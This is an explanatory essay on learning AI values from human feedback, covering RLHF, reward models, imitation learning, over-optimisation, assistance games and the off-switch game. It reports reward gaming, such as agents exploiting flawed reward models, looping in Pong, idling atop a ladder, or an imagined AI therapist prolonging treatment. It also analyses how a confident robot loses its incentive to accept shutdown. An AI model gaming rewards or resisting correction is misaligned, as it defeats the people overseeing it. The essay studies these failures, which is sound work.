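# Teaching AI Human Values Through Interaction, and Whether It Can Scale

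## What does it mean for an AI to learn values through interaction?

Learning values through interaction is a family of methods for training artificial intelligence. The AI acts, a person judges the result, corrects it or answers a question, the AI's behaviour shifts a little, and the cycle repeats. Chatbot developers rely heavily on these methods, usually together with written guidelines and example conversations. The standing objection is that human feedback is hard to scale, because few people are available to give it and they work slowly and make mistakes, while a single AI system may act millions of times a day. One reply is that people need not judge everything if they give detailed feedback on the few unusual situations where it matters most.

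For the purposes of training, a value is a disposition to prefer some outcomes or conduct to others, and it shows in behaviour. An assistant values honesty if it keeps telling the truth when a lie would be better received. This definition leaves open whether the assistant cares about honesty, or about anything. Researchers use the term loosely. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on getting AI to act in line with human values and found that the definitions, when papers gave them, were "diverse and often shallow".

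The behavioural definition at least makes values measurable. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models 550 value-laden questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, sampled five answers to each, and had another model classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance. But a model's answers about immigration may differ from what it does when it can act, and this kind of test cannot detect a disposition that appears only in circumstances nobody has tried.

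### Why not write the values down?

The obvious alternative to learning values through interaction is to write a formula that scores every outcome and have the machine maximise the score. Alan Turing agreed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that it appears impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, including those arising from traffic lights. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, adds in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) that even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, because a capable system optimises whatever the formula contains, including its mistakes. Machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number, so perhaps it could find the specification in data about people. A reader objected in a comment on the essay, and Shah largely agreed, that this only moves the difficulty, because many different goals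 fit the same human actions and somebody still has to specify how the machine should interpret those actions.

Companies publish written guidance that leaves much to the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. They set a few absolute prohibitions where errors would be too harmful, and otherwise prefer judgement to rules because rules don't cover every situation. They also worry that a model required to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. OpenAI likewise asks, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), that models understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address.

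A written constitution for an AI depends on a reader who already knows what its words mean. Anthropic states that where its constitution uses an ethical term without further definition, the term has its ordinary meaning in that context, and that human practice supplies the content. An AI given the text therefore still has to learn that practice from somewhere.

### An assistant that hears secrets

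Suppose an assistant serves everybody in a small engineering firm. An employee tells it she is applying for a job elsewhere, and a week later her manager asks it whether she seems settled. Most people would want it to keep her confidence. Then a technician tells it he has disconnected the gas alarm because it kept going off, and asks it to keep this secret. Most people would want it to refuse, and probably to make sure that someone hears about the alarm. People would disagree about many cases that fall between these two.

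The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do or say. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The developers begin with pretraining, in which they use an enormous collection of books, news articles, computer code and online conversation to adjust those numbers until the network is good at predicting how a text continues. They bring in people's judgements of the assistant's own conduct only after pretraining. They might show someone two replies to the manager, one that mentions the job search and one that politely declines to discuss a colleague, and ask which is better. Each recorded judgement is called a label, and a label that picks the better of two replies is called a comparison.

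People can't judge every reply, so developers commonly use the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would judge one. They then adjust the policy so that its replies score well. Adjusting a policy towards whatever earns a higher score is called reinforcement learning. When the score comes from a reward model built on human labels, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers on feedback for language systems and described these steps as the general recipe. Using the recipe to teach values is fairly recent. None of the 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 that the survey examined closely aimed at human values; the researchers wanted better translations and livelier dialogue.

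Developers can collect all their labels in one batch before training, or they can collect online feedback, which means labeling what the current policy does during training. The difference matters because training changes the policy. After some training, the assistant may stop revealing the job search and start hinting at it instead, perhaps by suggesting that the manager talk to her about her future at the firm. If the original batch contained no hints, none of its labels directly covers that behavior.

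### How much must it learn, and for how long?

An AI could try to learn everything a person values, or only enough to act well in some area. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described both ends of this range in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious learner knows a person's preferences about the very long term, so if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow learner knows that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants a bug fixed without new ones appearing. In the engineering firm, narrow learning means finding out which remarks the staff want kept private. Ambitious learning would require working out what privacy is for and how much it should matter in future societies.

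In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah draws the line between narrow and ambitious learning slightly differently. He describes narrow learning as producing the wanted behaviour in some domain, with no expectation that it will extend to new circumstances. It need not involve an explicit picture of what people value, so plain imitation counts. Ambitious learning tries to recover the criteria by which people judge. But he points out that people often have not developed criteria for situations no human has met, and in those cases more labels will not help.

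Christiano raises the main worry about the narrow approach. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, but a system that has learned only to handle appointments and bugs would offer little guidance about which of those plans to want. He answers that some narrow goals apply broadly. People want to remain in effective control of the AI systems they use, and they want to understand their own wishes better. A machine that had robustly learned those two goals could use its full abilities to pursue them, and keep asking its users questions as circumstances changed. That seems right as far as it goes, but "effective control" is a difficult concept to teach, and Christiano concedes that the relation between narrow learning and control of very capable systems is poorly understood.

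The distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning matters to the objection about scale because a narrower domain needs less teaching. General-purpose assistants get limited benefit from this. Developers teach them narrowly, by judging one reply after another, but their domain is almost anything a person might type. Shah notes that the two ideas converge as the domain widens, because a narrow learner that behaves well on all possible inputs would have achieved most of the goal of ambitious value learning.

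Teaching can also happen once or continue for as long as the AI is in use. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. Kirk and colleagues criticise feedback research for assuming that preferences are stable and universal. The staff of the engineering firm, for example, may well want stricter discretion after a leak, and new colleagues may never have agreed to the old habits. Anthropic expects to keep revising its constitution for similar reasons. Continual teaching is probably the only kind that could stay right, but it makes human judgement a permanent expense.

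### Turing's child machine

Turing raised this concern when the field was beginning. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he estimated the work of programming one by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote. He proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then educating it.

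The education would use rewards and punishments, which Turing defined without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes the events shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to recur. Reinforcement learning now works in a similar way. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

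Turing then pointed out that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil receives at most one bit of information from each. Each signal takes one of two forms, so *n* signals can convey at most 2ⁿ different messages, and twenty can single out one possibility from about a million. His example was a child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem British schoolchildren used to memorize, by guessing, and who would be very sore by the end from being hit for every wrong guess.

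His remedy was a second channel, which he called "unemotional". The teacher uses rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, then teaches mostly through that language. This greatly reduces the number of rewards and punishments needed, because a sentence can convey far more than a punishment can.

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence," Turing's 1950 paper, already contains the outline of the modern dispute. When a person chooses the better of two replies, the choice conveys at most one yes-or-no answer, like the rewards and punishments Turing described. Critics who doubt that this method can scale argue that people cannot supply enough of these comparisons. Others reply that people should give detailed feedback where it matters, which is a version of Turing's proposal to instruct the machine in language as well. Turing did not discuss how a teacher would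 find the unusual cases. He also did not consider a teacher who is wrong, since in his example of a machine told to do its homework, the machine's stored facts include that everything the teacher says is true.

### What pretraining changes

A pretrained language model starts with far more than the child's mind Turing imagined, which he compared to a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The model's training text contains a vast amount of human moral talk, including people keeping secrets, betraying them, and arguing afterwards about who was right. The limit on what rewards and punishments can teach still holds, but it applies only to what the teacher has to add. If pretraining has left about a thousand plausible ways for the assistant to handle confidences, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could, in the best case, identify the right one.

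Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this is roughly how training works. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many different characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, a label about the job search is evidence that the assistant is the discreet colleague rather than the office gossip, and it need not teach the model what a secret is. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

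In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. Adding such a direction while the model writes pushes the text towards the trait. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, they could extract working directions after 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from the pretraining phase still steered the finished assistant. Training on comparisons mostly weakened their effect, so that adding the same direction produced less malicious or sycophantic text. However, the early directions were only rough versions of the final ones, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. All four traits in the study were also much cruder than a skill like knowing when to break a confidence.

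Other researchers have studied how much information later training has to supply. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Let C(T) be the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on task T, and C(T | θ) the length of the shortest such program that may also use a trained model θ. The information the model contains about the task is then C(T) − C(T | θ). They found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes (1.2 million bits) could adapt models to perform strongly on some tasks.

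That is tiny compared with the model, but a teacher who could only answer yes or no would need to give 1.2 million answers to send a file of that size. Shorter programs may exist, since the measurements give only upper bounds. Getting the best performance from a model fresh from pretraining, however, often took megabytes or even gigabytes, so the later stages of training contribute substantially. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for discretion.

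How much later training changes a model's values depends heavily on the kind of training. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances as the models first imitated example conversations and then learned from comparisons. Imitation caused most of the change, and did so quickly. One small model trained on real chatbot conversations became much more neutral about immigration, with the probability of a neutral answer rising by 0.38 in about the first tenth of the training steps. The same model trained on a different set of examples became more supportive instead. Training on a standard set of comparisons afterwards moved most stances by less than 0.2, though one algorithm raised support on climate change by 0.27.

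The researchers' explanation is that the better and worse replies in such data usually express the same values. If both replies to the manager keep the secret and one is only better phrased, the model learns phrasing from the comparison. When the researchers built comparisons between replies with sharply different values, the stances did change.

Developers can also intervene earlier, during pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) varies this stage and then gives every model the same later training, which aims to instill a character defined by a constitution of 35 articles.

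Human feedback now largely selects and corrects what a model has already learned from the human record, whereas Turing's teacher had to start from almost nothing. This strengthens the case for teaching by a few careful judgements, at least where that record is rich. It helps less in situations the record hardly covers, arguably including that of an assistant that hears the private remarks of an entire firm.

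### Four things that decide whether teaching can keep up

One question about scaling is how many labels the assistant needs before it handles ordinary confidences reliably, given what it already learned in pretraining. Another is how to cover rare cases. The disconnected gas alarm may turn up once in a million conversations, so an assistant could have an excellent record without ever having met such a case. Somebody has to find or invent one before anyone can give feedback on it.

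The content of each judgement matters too. The assistant learns much less from "The second reply is better" than from an explanation that the job search endangers nobody while the missing alarm could kill someone. Finally, the judges' competence matters. The manager and the employee would label the first case differently, and a tired rater may prefer the smoother reply. There are trade-offs between these factors. An explanation may replace thousands of comparisons, but a wrong explanation, if the assistant learns it well, can do more damage than a wrong click.

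## How do human judgements train an AI, and why must they keep coming?

The method that chatbot developers use grew out of an experiment with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write a formula for, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which makes it impractical for a person to score every moment. So they trained a reward model to do the scoring, and used the person's time to improve that model.

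Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that the reward model currently scores highly. In the second, the software shows a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". In the third, the reward model trains on the accumulated answers until it predicts them well. It then scores the policy's next attempts, which supply the next clips.

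### What one answer changes

The reward model gives every moment a number, and a clip's score R is the sum of those numbers. To connect scores with choices, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

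The formula also applies to written replies. Suppose the assistant in the engineering firm has drafted two replies to the manager who asks whether an employee seems settled. The reward model scores the discreet reply, A, at 0.2 and a reply that hints at her job search, B, at 1.0. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 0.31. The person picks A. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, here 1.17. The slope of the loss has size 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 for each score, negative for A and positive for B. A step of size 0.5 therefore raises A by 0.345 to 0.545 and lowers B by the same amount to 0.655, which increases the predicted probability of A to 0.47. The scores move more when the model gave the person's answer a lower probability. If it had already given A a probability of 0.95,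 the same step would have moved each score by only 0.025.

In a real network, the step changes the two scores by adjusting the weights, which also changes the scores of similar replies. A few hundred answers can therefore guide millions of actions, but a mistaken answer can also distort the scores of similar replies. The researchers allowed for careless raters by assuming that one answer in ten was random.

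### What the first experiments cost

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained directly on the task's true score. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. The policy never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score. An untrained policy rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the game's score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, though the researchers made those comparisons themselves.

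Each experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, and they judged less than 1% of what the policy did. In an Atari game, the policy trained for 50 million steps, and raters compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which covered 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. Watching all 50 million steps at normal speed would have taken more than 900 hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. But judging whether an assistant was right to break a confidence takes longer than judging whether one car has overtaken another, which any contractor can see at a glance.

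The form of the question also affected how much human effort was needed. People found it easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores, and on the robotics tasks the reward model learned much better from comparisons. It learned far less from single frames than from clips, partly because raters needed a while to understand what they were looking at. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which this initial step no longer took up most of the rating time.

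They also tested a way of choosing which clips to show people. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, generated ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation, and later work on active querying has tried to find better ways to choose pairs.

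The timing of the labels mattered more. When the researchers gathered all the labels at the start, using simulated raters who answered according to the true score, the policies often did badly. In Pong, a policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had learned from clumsy early play, which had no endless volleys, and it had captured only part of what makes play good. Training then led the policy into situations that the reward model had not learned to judge. The need for labels did fall over time, and the standard schedule cut the rate of questions by about half once the number of steps had doubled.

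### Teachers who had to stay and watch

Before 2017, people usually taught such systems live. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch a program act and press one key for good and another for bad. Their method, TAMER, fits a model of the trainer's signals and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It leaves planning ahead to the trainer, who can punish a badly placed Tetris piece at once, without waiting for the game to be lost. Nine people trained Tetris players this way, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. Some automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they had still learned nothing after their first hundred games.

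This speed depends on an attentive trainer. People need at least a fifth of a second to react, so in fast tasks the program has to spread each signal over the moments just before it. The program learns nothing when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. After training, it can act alone, but it improves only while somebody is watching. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that TAMER had worked on tasks that a program could learn orders of magnitude faster than theirs. They had raters judge recorded clips, while their policy practised against the reward model for hundreds of hours with nobody watching.

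Live teaching also revealed that human feedback can be awkward to learn from, because people can grade an action against what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good.

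The researchers built a method called COACH around this habit. It treats each signal as an estimate of the action's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the expected future reward if the AI takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual, and V is the expected future reward if it acts as usual from the start. As a good action becomes the AI's usual choice, its advantage shrinks to zero, which fits the way trainers stop praising what they take for granted. COACH makes the latest action more or less likely in proportion to the signal, allowing for the trainer's reaction time. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each.

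TAMER struggled on the same robot because it treats each signal as a fixed grade. After a burst of rewards for staying still, a later, weaker reward lowered its estimate for staying, and the robot drove off. COACH also has faults. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that it can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback that trainers might plausibly give, and proved that a modified version converges under all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to the game Minecraft, where it had to learn from raw pixels.

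If people grade a learner against what they expect of it, their grades go out of date as it improves. For example, the praise a poorly trained dog gets for its first decent step would mislead a well-trained dog. This is probably less of a problem with comparisons, because the rater judges two clips against each other rather than against a memory of earlier behaviour.

### Why copying a good example is not enough

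A teacher can also supply the right action instead of a verdict. The simplest method is to record an expert and train the policy to imitate the recording. But an expert seldom gets into difficulty, so the recording rarely shows how to recover. For instance, an assistant trained only on perfectly discreet conversations has no example of what to do after letting a hint slip.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copier errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. One error may take the copier somewhere unfamiliar, where it may keep erring until the end. There are T chances to make that first error, each with probability of about ε, and the error can spoil up to T steps. The extra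 penalty can therefore be as large as T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and one error per thousand decisions, that is 10.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), trains the learner on situations it reaches itself. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains to copy it. The learner then acts for itself, and the expert records the right action for each situation it reaches. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In the example above, the bound would be 0.2 if u were 2. But if one mistake can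 ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. The disconnected gas alarm is arguably such a case.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps by the human expert did not help the plain copier, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to return from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the copier tended to get stuck right against one. DAgger put Mario in that position during training, and the copier learned from the expert's answers how to get out.

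*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the quadratic penalty comes from how researchers had trained and analysed the copier. Suppose the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action, as it is for language models. Suppose also that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses one set of parameters throughout. Then the penalty for plain copying also grows only linearly, and asking the expert for corrections is not guaranteed to help without further assumptions. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, a simple copier's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems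 that tend to settle down by themselves. More elaborate policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at once, avoided the problem in the paper's simulations.

So the theoretical case for continual correction is stronger for robots than for models that write text, although Foster and colleagues accept that copiers are often unstable in practice and that current theory does not fully explain why. Roboticists still use continual correction. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), people steered robot arms through tasks such as inserting bread and hanging a cup, and the policies then trained on those attempts. Each DAgger round raised the success rate and reduced the steering needed in the next.

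*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an attempt to end the corrections, because expert operators are hard to add as fast as robots. Human demonstrations and interventions produced the starting policy. Up to 96 robots then worked on their own, while operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. Marking an attempt takes far less effort than taking over the controls. When a robot failed, the software took roughly the last three seconds before the failure, searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what the robots had done there. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. But this works for packing phones because anyone can see whether the phone is in the box, and because some robots had already succeeded in similar situations.

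### Pushing a fixed score too hard

Training also needs fresh labels because a learned reward model only approximates human judgement. If training pushes the policy far enough, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and its score keeps rising while people would like its behaviour less and less. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In one common form, answers grow longer because the reward model overrates long answers.

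The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from the original policy. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy trains on

R(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before this training, and β sets the strength of the brake. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. A strong brake keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, at the price of learning less.

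Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a smaller one on its labels. They could then train a policy on the small model and check every stage against the gold one, which would be far too expensive with people. More labels and a larger learned reward model both reduced the damage, while the size of the policy did not change the shape of the curve relating the gold model's score to the amount of optimisation.

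Gao and his colleagues trained against a reward model that stayed fixed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what happens when developers repeatedly collect new labels on the latest policy's answers. They ran four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After the first round, a policy's gold score fell below zero once it had moved more than about 200 units of KL divergence. By the fourth round, policies trained on refreshed reward models kept positive scores even at that distance. Most of the gain came within three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four with every method they tried.

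Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, and clearly better than using only the latest batch, so old judgements remained useful. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also helped. Policies that continued from where they had stopped often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit an earlier reward model.

The experiment used small models, with a policy of 410 million parameters, and a simulated rater that was never tired or inconsistent. Feedback from real people may well give a worse result. Still, a few well-timed batches of labels achieved most of the possible improvement, which supports a moderate conclusion about scale. The labels had to keep coming while the policy was changing, but not at a constant rate for every action it took.

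### When a sincere answer misleads

Raters can make mistakes or prefer flattery to truth. But comparisons can mislead even when raters are competent and honest, because people like to see things going well. They tend to choose whichever of two clips from an unfinished task makes later success look more likely. A reward model that treats each choice as a judgement only of what happens within the clip will then learn to reward the prospect of success.

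Christiano and colleagues noticed a harmless version of this. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, their robots did slightly better than with the true score. They suggested that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which gave the policy earlier feedback. They had told their human raters to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. That should limit the effect, but a person watching one car close in on another can hardly ignore what is about to happen.

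The habit can be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with three states. An agent starts in a waiting state, passes through an intermediate state where it loses 1 point, and reaches a goal worth a large reward, then returns to the waiting state. It can also choose to remain in the intermediate state. If the goal is worth 20 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, a full circuit takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward contains one small error, with the intermediate state valued at +1 instead of −1 because people are pleased to see the agent get there. Under the learned reward, a full circuit earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The policy that maximizes the learned reward is therefore to stay there forever,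 which actually loses a point at every step and is the worst possible result.

They proved that in this world any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends leads to the worst policy if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They also showed where the confusion can come from. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and choose by how good the future looks, the standard Bradley-Terry fit recovers each state's value (its future prospects) instead of its reward. This result assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of the same kind doesn't help. With longer clips, the fit gives a mixture of value and reward.

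The proof about the worst policy covers only the three-state world, but similar failures have happened elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must cross a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer periods. A reward model trained on choices between good therapists' transcripts might reward the short abstentions. Cured patients leave and generate no more reward, so the highest-scoring therapist would repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

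How serious this is depends on what people are judging. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the possibility that they compare the agent's choices with the best ones it could have made. The reward model then learns something close to the optimal advantage, a version of COACH's quantity measured against ideal behaviour instead of the agent's current behaviour. The best action scores zero and every other action scores less. Waiting on the ladder would lose points, because climbing towards the key was the better choice. If the model learned this quantity exactly, the best policy would be the same as under the true reward, which may help explain why the standard method works as often as it does. However, agents in that study did poorly in a number of test environments when the model learned only an approximation.

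## When should an AI that is unsure of our values ask?

RLHF treats the learned reward as the goal itself. When that reward is wrong, as it was for the agent that stayed at the top of the ladder, training gives the policy no incentive to check with anyone. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed instead that the AI serve a goal it has not fully learned and treat what people do as evidence about that goal. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

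### The assistance game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same environment and see each other's actions. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. After every step both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ. The robot therefore does well only if the human gets what she actually wants, and it gains nothing by fooling her into approving. It also doesn't adopt her desires as its own. If a robot learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, its job is to make coffee for them.

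Earlier methods tried to infer θ by watching an expert work efficiently, but an efficient demonstration can be a poor lesson. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, and the robot at first considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects efficient work would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that she values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Teaching is therefore part of the best joint strategy,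 even though it isn't written into the rules.

### What a question is worth

The robot can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask. An essay on Arbital describes a robot that has to deliver an item and assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting it at home and 40% to her wanting it at the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and to the wrong place 0. Suppose also that asking subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and annoyance, and that she answers correctly.

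| Action | She wants it at home (60%) | She wants it at the office (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to home | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Deliver to the office | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then deliver | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Asking is clearly best here, and would be at any cost below 0.4. More generally, let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. Acting on the guess loses (1 − p)L on average, so asking is worthwhile as long as (1 − p)L is greater than c, which means as long as

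p < 1 − c/L

With L = 1 and c = 0.1, the robot should stop asking once it is 90% sure. If the item is medicine that the user may need at work, and wrongly taking it home is a loss of 20, the robot should ask until it is 99.5% sure that home is right.

This is encouraging for the view that people need not judge everything. A robot could make a million ordinary deliveries, each with 97% confidence, without asking anyone, and save its questions for the medicine. But the rule needs good estimates of p and L. A robot will ask too little if it is overconfident or doesn't know that medicine matters. The user's answers also have to be reliable. If a fifth of them are wrong, the confidence below which the robot should ask about an ordinary delivery drops from 90% to 70%.

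### Why doubt is a reason to accept correction

A robot can also ask by giving a person the chance to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

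Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot loses nothing by leaving the switch alone, because the human presses it only when the action would hurt her.

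The argument weakens when the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 6e, which beats acting at once as long as e is below about 43%. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if she errs less than about 3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result, proving that when people have limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain.

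So the robot's incentive to accept correction shrinks as it learns. That is harmless if what it has learned is true, but a robot that has become confident in a mistake no longer has a reason to accept correction when it would help most.

### Why the questions can't all come first

Rohin Shah uses an analogy with driving to argue against having an AI ask everything at the start and then act on a settled goal. To program a car to get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without any sensors, programmers would have to predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, because small errors would build up along the way. A car with sensors only has to detect that it is drifting and steer back. Control theory, the mathematics of such systems, supports the intuition. For many motion tasks, engineers can guarantee that a controller with feedback will succeed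 against any disturbance up to a certain size, while some disturbance can typically defeat a plan fixed in advance.

New technologies and circumstances keep changing what people want, so learning a complete goal only once is like driving without sensors. An AI that acted for centuries on narrow knowledge of people's wants would need fresh information to keep up with them. It could also get that information by watching what people do, so Shah doesn't conclude that it must stop every few moments to ask.

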